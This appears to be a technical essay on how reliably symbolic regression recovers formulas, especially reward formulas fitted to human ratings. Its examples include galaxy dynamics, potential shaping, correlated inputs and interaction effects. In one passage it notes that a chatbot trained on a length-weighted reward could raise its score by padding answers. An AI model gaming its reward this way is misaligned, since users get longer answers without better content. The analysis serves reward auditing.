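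Hauger, Scholl and Kutyniok (2024), in *Robust Identifiability for Symbolic Recovery of Differential Equations*, calculated how far noise can shift these values and set thresholds accordingly. Their test can return "unique", "not unique" or no verdict. In simulations with linear equations, it recognised unique equations until the noise level reached $10^{-1}$, but non-unique ones only up to about $10^{-5}$. The test is therefore least likely to give a clear answer when several equations fit the data.

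Noise can also hide a formula that exact data would have identified. In *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data* (2022), Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues generated data from known formulas, added noise and ranked candidate formulas by description length. With 100 points from one formula, the true formula always ranked first at noise levels below about 0.6. Above that level, other formulas ranked higher on some datasets, and above 2 they did so on virtually all of them. The top-ranked formulas at high noise were trivial ones such as $y = \text{constant}$.

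They explain the switch as a contest between the true formula and the constant. The constant wins once the true formula's better fit no longer pays for its extra length. For large datasets this happens at a noise level of about

$$s_{\max} \approx \sqrt{\frac{V N}{2\Delta + (k-1)\log N}}.$$

Here $V$ is the variance of the true formula's output, $N$ the number of points, $k$ the number of fitted constants, and $\Delta$ the extra nats needed to encode the formula's structure. For a formula with $V = 1$, three constants and $\Delta = 10$, the limit is about 1.9 with 100 points and about 3.5 with 400. Beyond this limit, no method can find the true formula from the data alone, and another formula may overtake the true one before that point.

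If people's ratings are noisy enough, the best-scoring formula will be short whatever those people care about. *Bayesian symbolic regression* (2025) reports that near this noise level, a set of different formulas can explain the same data in conflicting ways. An auditor should therefore check how noisy the data were before treating a short fitted formula as evidence of a simple objective.

Formulas have an advantage when there is little noise. The selected formula then predicted new points as accurately as the noise allowed, while the error of neural networks trained on the same points stopped falling. However, that comparison used data generated by a formula, and human preferences may not follow one.

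### The galaxy case

Astronomers have a real dataset that several formulas fit. In the outer parts of galaxies, stars and gas orbit faster than the gravity of the visible matter can explain. The radial acceleration relation connects the acceleration expected from visible matter, $g_{\text{bar}}$, to the observed acceleration, $g_{\text{obs}}$. Most astronomers attribute the difference to dark matter. A rival theory, Modified Newtonian Dynamics (MOND), changes the laws of motion or gravity at very low accelerations.

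MOND fixes only the two ends of the relation. At high accelerations $g_{\text{obs}} = g_{\text{bar}}$, and at very low ones $g_{\text{obs}} = \sqrt{g_0\,g_{\text{bar}}}$ for some constant $g_0$. *Modified Newtonian Dynamics (MOND)* (2025) explains that nobody has clearly derived the curve between them from first principles, so astronomers infer it from data. They had mostly assumed one of three forms, called Simple, Standard and RAR.

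Desmond and colleagues scored every formula of up to nine nodes instead, about 22.4 million of them, on 2,696 points from 147 galaxies. With $x$ for $g_{\text{bar}}$ in units of $10^{-10}$ metres per second squared, the winner was

$$g_{\text{obs}} = 0.84\left(\lvert x - 0.02\rvert^{0.38} + x\right).$$

The most probable formula in the search beat the Simple form by 56 nats, the RAR form by 58 and the Standard form by 343. It also beat a more flexible curve with four free constants by 34 nats. Its probability among all the formulas searched was 93%.

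Taken literally, the winning formula counts against MOND. At high accelerations it gives 0.84 times the expected value, and at very low ones it levels off at a constant. Only one of the ten best formulas had the square-root behaviour that MOND requires. But plotting the winner shows a strange feature near $x = 0.02$, where the curve drops to a sharp point and then rises again as the visible matter's pull gets weaker. Desmond and colleagues could not match this to anything in the data. They think it probably comes from the nine-node limit, since a sharp corner is the simplest way to change a curve's slope.

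Their decisive test used artificial data. They generated new values of $g_{\text{obs}}$ from the RAR form,

$$g_{\text{obs}} = \frac{x}{1 - e^{-\sqrt{x/g_0}}},$$

with $g_0 = 1.127$ and the same number of points, accelerations and measurement errors as in the real data. Then they ran the same search. Fifteen formulas scored better than the law that had generated the data. The best was $0.0091 + 0.63x + \sqrt{x}$, by 6.3 nats, or odds of more than 500 to 1. The measured accelerations run from about 0.008 to 65, and over that range the two compare as follows:

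| $x$ | True law | Winning formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.111 | 0.115 |
| 0.1 | 0.388 | 0.388 |
| 1 | 1.64 | 1.64 |
| 10 | 10.5 | 9.5 |
| 65 | 65.0 | 49.0 |

The formulas agree almost perfectly in the middle of the range and separate towards the top, where the data evidently aren't good enough to show which is right. The uncertainties on the leading formulas also look much too small. Most of those that become proportional to $x$ at high accelerations have a constant of proportionality of about 0.64, with an uncertainty of about 0.003, when the true value is 1. That uncertainty is calculated assuming the formula has the right structure, so it doesn't account for the possibility that the structure is wrong.

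A second artificial dataset came from a version of MOND that includes the gravity of a galaxy's surroundings. The true law has 59 nodes, too many for the search to reach. When Desmond and colleagues scored it directly, it still did about 130 nats worse than the best short formula, because encoding the law's structure alone takes 140 nats.

Desmond and colleagues conclude that these data can neither demonstrate nor rule out MOND. They also say that more points of the same kind would not be enough to rank the true law first. This is hard to reconcile with the finding by Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues that enough data overcome any finite amount of noise. A likely reason is that some wrong formulas fitted the artificial data slightly better than the true law did. Desmond and colleagues mention a small bias in their fitted constants, which extra points would not remove. Both groups would agree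 that a wider range of accelerations helps.

The question was still open when Desmond reviewed it in 2025 and called for better measurements. *MIGHTEE-HI* (2025) added new galaxies, but they cover a small range of accelerations, and the analysis again fitted forms chosen in advance. *Cusps, cores, and one acceleration* (October 2026) still used the Simple and RAR forms, since the theory specifies neither.

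### Different rewards, same behaviour

The same problem arises when fitting a reward formula to an agent's behaviour or to people's preferences, with an extra source of ambiguity, because rewards that look very different can make the same policy optimal.

Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards, so that a reward $t$ steps ahead counts only $\gamma^t$ as much, for some $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Let $\Phi$ be any function that gives each state a number, called its potential. Potential shaping replaces the reward $r$ for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ by

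$$r' = r + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over a whole run, the added amounts come to

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \gamma^2[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)] + \dots = -\Phi(s_0).$$

Every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. The first potential remains, and it depends only on the starting state, which the agent can't change. Every policy's total from that state shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, credit this result to Ng and colleagues, who proved it in 1999 for every environment.

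A house with three states makes this concrete. Let $x$ be 0 when the house is cold, 1 when it is mild and 2 when it is warm. Heating raises $x$ by one and switching off lowers it by one, within those limits. The short reward is 1 if the house ends the hour warm and 0 otherwise. Now take $\gamma = 0.5$ and the arbitrary potential $\Phi(x) = 9x - 5x^2$. With $x'$ for the state at the end of the hour, the shaped reward is

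$$r' = -2x'^2 + 4x' + 5x^2 - 9x.$$

The totals below assume that the controller takes the listed action once and the best actions from then on:

| State | Action | Short reward | Long reward | Total, short | Total, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | Heat | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Cold | Off | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mild | Heat | 1 | −4 | 2 | −2 |
| Mild | Off | 0 | −4 | 0.5 | −3.5 |
| Warm | Heat | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
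| Warm | Off | 0 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Heating is the best action in every state under both rewards, and by the same margin. A reader of the long formula would probably get this wrong, because the part that depends on $x'$ is largest at $x' = 1$, which suggests that the designer wanted a mild house, and because switching the heating off in a warm house earns the higher immediate reward. The equivalence also requires the same $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0$, a controller maximizes only the current hour's reward, so it would keep a warm house warm under the short reward and switch the heating off under the long one.

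Skalse and colleagues worked out what various kinds of data leave undetermined even when the supply is unlimited:

| Data | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|
| The full policy of a perfect agent | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
| The full policy of an agent that errs more when less is at stake | Potential shaping, and how reward divides among the possible outcomes of an action |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Potential shaping with equal potential at all starting states, and rewards the agent can never reach |
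| Noisy comparisons of fragments of runs | Only the rewards of impossible transitions |

The noise in these comparisons follows the same kind of formula as the Bradley-Terry model. This noise is useful because how often a judge errs shows how much better one run is than the other, whereas error-free judgments show only which is better. This works only if the noise has exactly the assumed form, which is unlikely with real judges. Adding a constant to all of a chatbot reward model's scores for one prompt is a simple case of potential shaping, with the prompt as the starting state.

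Most of this ambiguity is harmless while the system stays in the environment that supplied the data, because all the remaining rewards lead to the same best policy, but it matters when the environment changes. Suppose that heating a mild house makes it warm half the time and otherwise leaves it mild. A reward of 1 for warm and 0 for mild averages 0.5, as does a reward of −9 for warm and 10 for mild, and both lead to the same best policy in this house. If better insulation then makes heating work every time, heating a mild house earns 1 under the first reward and −9 under the second. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that if the data don't determine how reward is divided among the possible outcomes, the learned reward can take essentially any value wherever the new environment behaves differently from the old one.

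### Fitted formulas and written ones

What an auditor can infer from a short formula depends on where it came from and how the system uses it. If developers wrote the formula and train the system on it, as with the heating formula, then the formula is the objective and identifiability is not an issue. The PixelCopter reward came from a search, but the agent trained on that exact expression, so a few lines of algebra were enough to determine what it rewarded. Even in these cases, the auditor shouldn't assume that each term reflects a separate goal of the designer, because potential shaping can add terms without changing the best policy. When two written rewards look different, it is worth checking whether a potential function accounts for the difference.

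A formula fitted to a system's behaviour, or to the scores of a neural reward model, supports a much weaker conclusion. It approximates those data over the range they cover, with the reported error. The auditor can't conclude that the system "cares about" the quantities in the formula, or that it ignores a quantity left out, because that quantity may have hardly varied in the data.

The auditor can still ask for the next-best formulas as well as the best one, find inputs on which they disagree, and collect new data there, as physicists did with waves of different heights. The auditor can also copy the artificial-data test from the galaxy study by writing down a known reward, generating judgements from it with the same inputs and noise, and running the same search. If the search doesn't return that reward or an equivalent one, its answer on the real judgements deserves little trust.

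Developers may also fit a formula to people's judgements and then use it as the training target. The auditor can read from the formula exactly what training rewards, but it is only one of several possible accounts of what those people wanted. A neural reward model fitted to the same judgements has the same weakness, so this is no reason to prefer the network. But with short formulas, the auditor can write out the alternatives side by side and calculate where their results differ.

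## When the formula changes with the dataset

When several formulas fit about equally well, chance variation in the sample determines which one a search returns, so a second sample from the same people can produce a different formula. This happens most easily when two inputs are correlated, meaning they rise and fall together.

### Two inputs that move together

Suppose developers want a short formula for how people rate a chatbot's answers. They measure each answer's length, $x_1$, and the number of correct facts in it, $x_2$, and rescale both to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each rating $y$ equals $x_1 + 2x_2$ plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Longer answers usually contain more correct facts, and in this sample the correlation between $x_1$ and $x_2$ is 0.99.

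The average squared gap between $x_1$ and $x_2$ is then $2(1 - 0.99) = 0.02$. Replacing the raters' rule with $3x_2$ therefore adds only 0.02 to the average squared error, and replacing it with $3x_1$ adds 0.08, while the noise alone contributes 1. The three formulas are nearly impossible to tell apart on this sample, but they disagree badly once length and facts separate:

| Answer | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $3x_1$ | $3x_2$ | $x_1 + 2x_2$ |
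|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, many facts | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Padded | 2 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Dense | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 4 |

With 100 ratings, the true rule fits better than $3x_2$ by about 1 nat on average, but its structure takes 4.8 nats more to encode under the description-length score, so the search will nearly always keep just one input. That input is usually facts, which have twice the weight, but $3x_1$ has the smaller error in about a quarter of samples. A chatbot trained on $3x_1$ can raise its score by padding, which is much easier than finding more facts, so training itself is likely to break the correlation between the two inputs.

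Keeping both inputs doesn't solve the problem. With $n$ ratings, noise $\sigma$ and correlation $\rho$, the standard error of each fitted weight is about

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n(1-\rho^2)}}.$$

With 100 ratings, the standard error of the weight on length is 0.71, seven times what it would be without the correlation. The true weight is 1, but the estimate is negative in about 8% of samples of 100 ratings and 22% of samples of 30. An auditor could easily mistake that minus sign for a penalty on long answers. The sum of the two weights has a standard error of 0.10, so the data give a precise estimate of the sum but not of either weight.

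Adrian, Soloff and Willett (2024), in *Stabilizing black-box model selection with the inflated argmax*, measured this kind of instability by removing one data point at a time. They generated 300 points from $y = x_1 + x_3$ plus noise, made $x_2$ a near copy of $x_1$, made $x_4$ and $x_5$ near copies of $x_3$, and added 195 unrelated inputs. They ran a sparse regression on 10,000 random subsets of the data and took the most frequent selection of inputs, which was the wrong pair, $x_2$ and $x_3$. When they removed a single point and repeated the procedure, the selection changed 14% of the time.

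They built that example to be difficult, but they also found instability in real data. They used a related method to choose which proteins to connect in a network, based on measurements of 11 proteins in 759 cells. When they fitted the network once to all the data, removing one cell changed the network 45% of the time. Choosing the most frequent network across 10,000 random subsets, as in the first example, reduced this to 11%.

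### Recovery under noise

Benchmarks with known answers show how often a search finds the right formula as the data get noisier. The field's shared benchmark is SRBench. Its best-known results come from *Contemporary Symbolic Regression Methods and their Relative Performance* (2021), which compared 14 symbolic methods. To test for exact recovery, SRBench rounds the constants in a formula, simplifies it, and checks whether it matches the true formula, apart from an added constant or a constant factor.

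Irwin, Mathiasen and Etminan (2026), in *Vitrify Exact Learning*, reprint SRBench's published scores beside those of their own new method. These are the percentages of 116 physics equations recovered, with noise as a fraction of the output's typical size:

| Method | No noise | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Feynman | 55.8 | 33.1 | 13.0 | 0.7 |
| GP-GOMEA | 26.8 | 11.0 | 5.1 | 1.6 |
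| DSR | 19.7 | 19.1 | 19.0 | 16.8 |
| Operon | 16.6 | 13.2 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| gplearn | 16.3 | 17.0 | 16.9 | 16.6 |
| Vitrify (2026) | 74.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0 |

All rows but the last are older results and don't show the current limit of the field, but the pattern is still informative. The methods that did best on exact data recovered almost none of the equations at 10% noise, and the two whose results held steady never recovered more than a fifth.

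Vitrify collapsed because it can handle noise only when there is a single input. In 325 of 390 noisy runs it returned no formula. An auditor should prefer this to the behavior of most searches, which always return their best candidate. PySR returned a formula for each of 389 noiseless datasets with one input. Of these formulas, 239 were accurate both inside and beyond the range of the data, and 42 were accurate inside it but failed beyond it.

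Without noise, the choice of sample rarely affected whether Vitrify solved an equation. Irwin and colleagues trained it on three random samples of rows for each equation, and it solved 84 equations every time, 29 never, and three only some of the time.

The 2025 edition of SRBench has no comparable series of noise levels, but it does include real measurements. Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues (2025), in *Call for Action*, ran 25 methods 30 times on each dataset. Among the datasets with a known law behind them, only one method recovered one law, which relates a pulsating star's brightness to the logarithm of its period. For Kepler's third law, with data on six planets, the closest formula was

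$$1.98\tanh(0.66a - 0.56) + 0.78,$$

where $a$ is the rescaled distance from the Sun. Its $R^2$ rounds to 1.00. But a hyperbolic tangent levels off, so the formula implies that very distant planets all take about the same time to go round, when the true period keeps growing as distance to the power 1.5.

Newer benchmarks disagree about how quickly noise reduces the recovery of equations. In *ERBench* (2026), PySR recovered about 30% of the equations, and its rate fell steadily as noise increased. Five other methods recovered almost none. *Beyond Error-Based Optimization* (2026) reports that PySR's recovery dropped towards zero as soon as there was any noise. The two papers used different problems, so neither rate can be applied to a reward formula.

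Noise changes the content of formulas as well as their accuracy. *Improving Neural Symbolic Regression with a Diverse Prior and Post-training Alignment* (2026) reports that Operon's formulas for the physics equations grew from 70 to 89 nodes as it fitted the added noise, so the extra nodes describe only the sample.

Changing the range of the inputs can matter as much as noise. *Rethinking Symbolic Regression Datasets and Benchmarks for Scientific Discovery* (2022) rebuilt the physics problems with more realistic values. AI Feynman's recovery rate fell from 53.0% on the original problems to 9.2% on the rebuilt ones, while DSR's fell from 19.1% to 15.8%.

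### Counting how often a term survives

One remedy is to repeat the search on slightly different data and count what comes back. *Ensemble-SINDy* (2021) does this for SINDy, the sparse regression over a library of terms:

1. Draw a new dataset of the same size from the original, allowing the same point to come up more than once. Each new dataset contains about 63% of the original points.
2. Run SINDy on it and note which terms have a weight other than zero.
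3. Repeat this many times, and average the weights.

If there are $B$ repeats and $w_j^{(b)}$ is the weight of term $j$ in repeat $b$, the term's survival rate, usually called its inclusion probability, is

$$p_j = \frac{1}{B}\,\#\left\{b : w_j^{(b)} \neq 0\right\}.$$

The user can then drop every term whose rate is below a threshold. On the protein data, Adrian and colleagues kept the connections that appeared in at least half of the refits. Removing one cell then changed the network only 1.3% of the time.

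*Convergence of uncertainty estimates in Ensemble and Bayesian sparse model discovery* (2023) proves that this kind of selection finds the correct terms, with exponential convergence. But when Adrian and colleagues simulated 100 small datasets of predators and prey, each with 21 noisy observations, ensemble SINDy with a threshold of 0.63 found exactly the right terms in only about 30% of them.

Sometimes there is no natural place for the threshold. *Uncertainty Quantification in Reduced-Order Gas-Phase Atmospheric Chemistry Modeling using Ensemble SINDy* (2024) examined the 100 best models of an ensemble, each with 113 candidate terms in three equations. The terms' survival rates clustered at zero and around 0.6, so many terms appeared in some models but not in others. Dropping terms by their survival rate made the predictions worse.

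Correlated inputs cause a subtler problem, because different refits can pick different inputs from the same correlated group, which lowers how often each one appears. In the example with $y = x_1 + x_3$, six pairs fit about equally well, each combining $x_1$ or $x_2$ with one of $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$. If each pair appears equally often, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each in half of the refits, and the other three are each in a third. A threshold of 0.3 keeps all five inputs, although no refit used more than two. A threshold of 0.4 keeps $x_1$ and $x_2$, which are copies of each other, but drops every candidate for the second term, and a threshold of 0.6 drops all five inputs.

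Adrian and colleagues recommend returning a set of formulas instead. Their method returns every formula that would win if the vote shares shifted slightly, and the permitted shift depends on how much instability the user will tolerate. On the 300-point dataset it returned exactly the six pairs, which fit on one line as "$x_1$ or $x_2$, with $x_3$, $x_4$ or $x_5$". Whichever of the 300 points was removed, the new set shared at least one formula with the original. A method that returned every possible formula would also pass this test, so the size of the set matters too. For the protein networks, the sets contained 1.58 networks on average. The two leading networks won 9.3% and 8.5% of the refits and differed by a single connection, so a biologist would know to test that connection next.

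For an auditor, the survival rate of a term measures how firmly the sample supports it, given the method and the list of candidates. It doesn't measure whether the term is correct. In a 2022 competition that de Franca, Virgolin and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Symbolic Regression for Data Science*, describe, ten of 20 inputs were irrelevant. PySR's best-ranked formula was the same at all three noise levels:

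$$7.1x_1 + x_2x_3 + 0.27x_6^2x_7.$$

Only the odd-numbered inputs mattered, so this formula includes two irrelevant inputs and omits seven relevant ones. It was wrong even though it stayed the same across the noise levels.

### Fitting one form to several datasets

Refitting only resamples the data that developers already have, so if length and facts coincide throughout the sample, they also coincide in every resample. The other remedy, multi-view symbolic regression, requires the same form to fit several datasets but allows the constants to differ.

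*A Search for the Underlying Equation Governing Similar Systems* (Loh, Schneegass and Tian, 2019) gives an early version, using the example of pendulums with different strings and weights that all obey one equation with different constants. A candidate formula's score is its average squared error over the datasets plus the variation in its constants that the other constants do not predict. A constant that stays the same across datasets adds nothing to the second term, so a long formula can count as simple if few of its constants change.

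The second quantity is essential, as the chatbot example shows. Ignore the noise, and let length and facts coincide exactly in the first dataset. Then add a second dataset of dense, encyclopedia-style answers in which $x_2 = 2x_1$. The raters' rule now gives $5x_1$, or equally $2.5x_2$:

| Form | Constants, first dataset | Constants, second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| $\theta x_1$ | 3 | 5 |
| $\theta x_2$ | 3 | 2.5 |
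| $\theta_1x_1 + \theta_2x_2$ | any pair with $\theta_1 + \theta_2 = 3$ | any pair with $\theta_1 + 2\theta_2 = 5$ |

All three forms fit both datasets perfectly if the constants can change between datasets. The one-way wave equation would also fit this way, with a new speed for each wave. If the constants must stay the same, only the third form fits both, and only with $\theta_1 = 1$ and $\theta_2 = 2$. The two datasets together therefore determine the weights exactly, though either one alone provides no information about them.

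Loh and colleagues lose some of this advantage because, to save computing time, they fit the constants to each dataset separately and examine how the constants vary afterwards. In this example, separate fits could return any of the permitted pairs and miss the one that the datasets share.

An auditor should therefore ask for the constants from each dataset as well as the common form. If a weight jumps from 3 to 5 between two groups of answers, a correlated input may be missing, or two groups of raters may want different things. New ratings of padded and dense answers would help to tell which.

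### Consequences for reward audits

This matters when developers fit a reward formula to judgements and then present its terms as an account of what people value. If they report only $3x_2$, a reader will conclude that raters care about facts and are indifferent to length. If they also report that $3x_1$ was selected in a quarter of the refits, the reader will know that the data barely distinguish the two formulas, which isn't apparent from the short formula alone.

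A useful report would include the correlations between inputs, how often each term survives refitting, the leading rival formulas, and the range of each weight across refits. The range matters most when it includes zero, because the sign of the weight then depends on the sample. The sign can also depend on which model produces the scores, as it does for the weight on sycophancy (flattering the user) in some reward formulas discussed later.

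Neural networks can differ even when developers train them on the same ratings. If longer answers in the dataset always contain more facts, the ratings don't determine how a network scores a padded answer, so two networks initialized with different random parameters can score it differently. Similarly trained reward models do disagree, as a later section shows.

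## When the terms cannot be read one at a time

Even when a formula has the right inputs and stable weights, a reader can misjudge it by taking its terms one at a time. This happens when inputs interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of another. The heating formula can be read term by term because a kilowatt-hour lowers the score by half a point at any temperature.

### An effect that changes sign

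Suppose raters want a chatbot's answer to contain either a worked example or a general explanation, but find it too long if it contains both. Let $x_1$ be how fully the answer works through an example and $x_2$ how fully it explains the general rule, each from 0 to 1. The reward is

$$r = 2x_1 + x_2 - 3x_1x_2.$$

The effect of $x_1$ on the score is the derivative $2 - 3x_2$, which is negative once $x_2$ exceeds 2/3. A reader who sees $+2x_1$ will probably conclude that a fuller example always raises the score, which is wrong for a third of $x_2$'s range. The effect of $x_2$ is $1 - 3x_1$, which is negative for two thirds of $x_1$'s range despite the $+x_2$ in the formula. An answer where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1 scores 0, the same as an answer where both are 0.

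The signs also depend on how one writes the formula. Measuring both inputs from their midpoints gives

$$r = 0.75 + 0.5(x_1 - 0.5) - 0.5(x_2 - 0.5) - 3(x_1 - 0.5)(x_2 - 0.5).$$

This is the same function, but explanation now has a negative weight. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, point out that effects can be moved between single-input terms and interaction terms without changing any prediction, so formulas that seem to contradict each other can be the same function. They propose a standard form in which an interaction term contains only what no function of fewer inputs could express. The second version above is in that form if answers are spread evenly over the range. If the inputs vary independently and $x_1$ averages 0.2, the weight on $x_2$ in the standard form becomes $+0.4$. An auditor who reports the sign of a term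 should therefore also report which set of answers it applies to.

### Ratios, powers and nested functions

Some formulas have no separate term for an input. In $x_1/x_2$, the effect of $x_1$ is ten times as large at $x_2 = 0.1$ as at $x_2 = 1$. In $x_1^{x_2}$, increasing $x_2$ raises the result if $x_1$ is above 1 and lowers it if $x_1$ is between 0 and 1.

De França, in *Symbolic Regression*, a set of lecture slides, gives a formula for a runner's marathon time in hours, based on the kilometres run in the previous four weeks, $k$, and the average training speed, $s$:

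$$5.14 - 0.24\sin s - 0.12s - 0.08\frac{k}{s} - 0.07\cos k - 0.02\tan(ks).$$

The formula fits about as well as a neural network (mean squared error of 0.029 against 0.030) and much better than a straight line (0.051). Read alone, the term $-0.12s$ would mean that faster training always predicts a faster race, but $s$ also appears in three other terms. Ignoring the tangent, for a runner who covered 60 km, raising the training speed from 9 to 10 km/h adds about 10 minutes to the predicted time, while raising it from 12 to 13 km/h removes about 19. The tangent is even harder to interpret, because it runs from minus to plus infinity every time the speed changes by about 0.05 km/h.

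Even the one term that looks meaningful is easy to misread. De França takes $k/s$ to be the expected race time, but $k$ is the distance run in training and $s$ is the training speed, so $k/s$ is the number of hours spent training. The term has a minus sign, so more training predicts a faster race.

Other formulas are partly readable. *SeqMaestro* (2026), a tool for analysing DNA sequences, found one with four inputs. Two of them raise or lower the prediction in proportion, whatever values the others take. The other two appear together inside an exponential, so a reader needs both values to know the effect of either.

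### Counting and detecting interactions

With $d$ inputs there are $d(d-1)/2$ possible pairs and $2^d - d - 1$ possible groups of two or more:

| Inputs | Pairs | Groups of two or more |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 11 |
| 10 | 45 | 1,013 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,048,555 |

*Alleviating Overfitting in Transformation-Interaction-Rational Symbolic Regression with Multi-Objective Optimization* (2025) explains that some search methods consider only pairs because of this growth. A short formula has an advantage here, because it can contain only a few interactions and the reader can see where they are. Two inputs interact only if they appear together inside a product, a ratio or a function.

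In a neural reward, any of these interactions could be present, so an auditor has to test for them. A simple test for a pair compares four scores:

$$r(1,1) - r(1,0) - r(0,1) + r(0,0).$$

The result is zero if the two effects add up. For the chatbot reward it is $0 - 2 - 1 + 0 = -3$, the weight on the product. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used this kind of test on fitted rewards with 15 inputs, varying two and holding the other 13 at their medians. This test would miss a pair that interacts only when some third input is unusually high or low.

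### Tools for measuring an input's effect

Researchers have several ways to summarize how much each input matters. Three of them are common for formulas:

- A partial effect is the derivative of the output with respect to one input. Averaging its size over the data gives an overall importance.
- A SHAP value compares the output with and without an input, for every subset of the other inputs, and takes a weighted average of the differences. The values for all the inputs add up to the gap between this output and the average output.
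- Integrated gradients start from a baseline $x'$ chosen by the user and add up the derivative along a straight line to the actual input $x$:

$$(x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial r}{\partial x_j}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha.$$

For a chatbot answer with a full example and a full explanation, and with answers spread evenly over the range, they give:

| Measure | Example, $x_1$ | Explanation, $x_2$ |
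|---|---|---|
| Weight in the formula | +2 | +1 |
| Partial effect | −1 | −2 |
| SHAP value | −0.125 | −0.625 |
| Integrated gradients from (0.5, 0.5) | −0.125 | −0.625 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | +0.5 | −0.5 |

All these numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The partial effects show that trimming either part slightly would raise the score. The answer scored 0.75 below average, and the SHAP values attribute most of that gap to the explanation. The integrated-gradients value for the example changes sign when the baseline changes. An auditor who reads "the example contributed +0.5" needs to know what the answer was compared with.

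Averages also hide the interaction. The average partial effects across all answers are $+0.5$ and $-0.5$, and a reader cannot tell from them that the effect of an example changes sign at $x_2 = 2/3$.

### A test on 100 physics equations

Imai Aldeia and de França (2021), in *Interpretability in Symbolic Regression*, tested eight such explainers on data from 100 physics equations, with 1,000 noiseless points per equation. They fitted ten kinds of model to the data, including linear regression, tree ensembles, a neural network and two formula searches, Operon and ITEA. ITEA forbids nested functions. Because they knew the true equations, they could apply each explainer to both the true equation and the fitted model and compare the results. They also checked whether small changes to the inputs changed the explanations.

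Partial effects and SHAP were the most robust, nearly always ranking the same input first under small perturbations. Integrated gradients were unstable on tree ensembles and on a nearest-neighbour model, where they scored below randomly generated explanations on one measure of stability. These models' outputs move in steps, so their derivatives are not very informative. The top-ranked input changed more often with LIME, which fits a small linear model around each point. With ELA, a relative of LIME that uses neighbouring data points, the top input stayed the same, but the method did worse than random on a test of whether its explanations predict how the output changes.

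The formulas were more accurate than the other eight kinds of model, and their explanations were the closest to the truth with every explainer except LIME. But Operon's median formula had 50 nodes and ITEA's had 100, and the two searches together recovered the exact equation in only about 42% of cases. Many of these formulas therefore yielded good explanations but were not easy to read.

The results were worse on four harder problems. In one, the true function was $6.87 + 11\cos(7.23x^3)$, which depends on only one of the five inputs. A typical ITEA formula was a sum of nine cosines involving all five, and at some points its partial effects gave $x$ no importance. These partial effects described the formula correctly even though they misdescribed the data, and an auditor needs a correct description of the formula if developers train a system on it.

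Explainers can also disagree when the fit is good. On another of the four problems, ITEA's predictions were almost perfect. On a scale from −1 to 1, its partial effects scored 1.00 for agreement with those of the true function, but its SHAP values scored −0.61. For Operon's formulas on the same problem, SHAP values scored 1.00 and partial effects scored 0.85. An auditor should use more than one explainer and check any disagreement against the formula itself.

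### Why use an explainer on a formula?

Proponents of formulas often say that formulas make tools such as SHAP and LIME unnecessary. *DeepPySR* (Chen, Vinsen and colleagues, 2026) contrasts "glass-box models with directly interpretable formulas" with black boxes that depend on these tools, which it considers unstable. But *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) used SHAP to rank the terms of an equation its own search had found by importance, even though the equation was a plain weighted sum, about as readable a structure as a search can produce.

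Even a simple weighted sum doesn't show which term matters most in practice, because that depends on how much each term varies in the data. Using SHAP to find out doesn't mean the formula is opaque. But if a reader can't tell the direction of an effect without software, calling the formula a glass box overstates how readable it is.

The best reply for formulas is that the exact derivative of a short formula is itself a short formula. If the derivative is $2 - 3x_2$, an auditor can set it to zero and find every point where the effect changes sign. Software can also compute exact derivatives of most neural networks, but only at a given input, so the auditor has to check one input after another. Imai Aldeia and de França found that exact derivatives also make a formula's partial effects fast to compute, at about 0.06 seconds for Operon's formulas against 1.09 for SHAP.

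This advantage shrinks as formulas get longer or more nested, since their derivatives are usually no shorter. Exact derivatives can also mislead because they describe only tiny changes. For the runner who covered 60 km, the tangent lowers the derivative with respect to speed by at least 1.2 hours per km/h, so the derivative is negative at every realistic speed where it exists. Yet the underlying trend from 9 to 10 km/h is upward. An auditor should compute derivatives and also compare scores for realistic changes.

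### Interactions in human preferences

How much this matters for rewards depends on whether people's preferences contain strong interactions. Oprea and Bâra (2026) report finding such interactions in *Preference learning in shades of gray*. They trained ten language models to predict which of two chatbot responses a person chose, using the 160,800 training pairs and 8,550 test pairs in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. They trained the models first on the text alone and then with four added features: response length, signs of refusal, toxicity, and similarity to the prompt.

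On their own, the features barely separated the responses that people chose from those they rejected. Chosen responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, and about 72–73% of both groups contained signs of refusal. Adding the features nevertheless improved all ten models. These are the results for the best one, measured by AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

| Inputs | AUC | Gain |
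|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.74 | |
| Text and refusal | 0.76 | 0.02 |
| Text and length | 0.77 | 0.03 |
| Text and similarity | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| Text and toxicity | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| Text and all four | 0.84 | 0.10 |

Oprea and Bâra attribute the improvement partly to interactions, but the experiment doesn't establish this. The separate gains add up to 0.16, more than the joint gain of 0.10, which suggests that the features overlap. The model's product terms multiply each feature by the network's representation of the text, not by another feature, and no version of the model leaves them out. An interaction with the text is still plausible. People may welcome a refusal when the request is dangerous and resent it when the request is harmless, in which case the two effects would cancel in the average.

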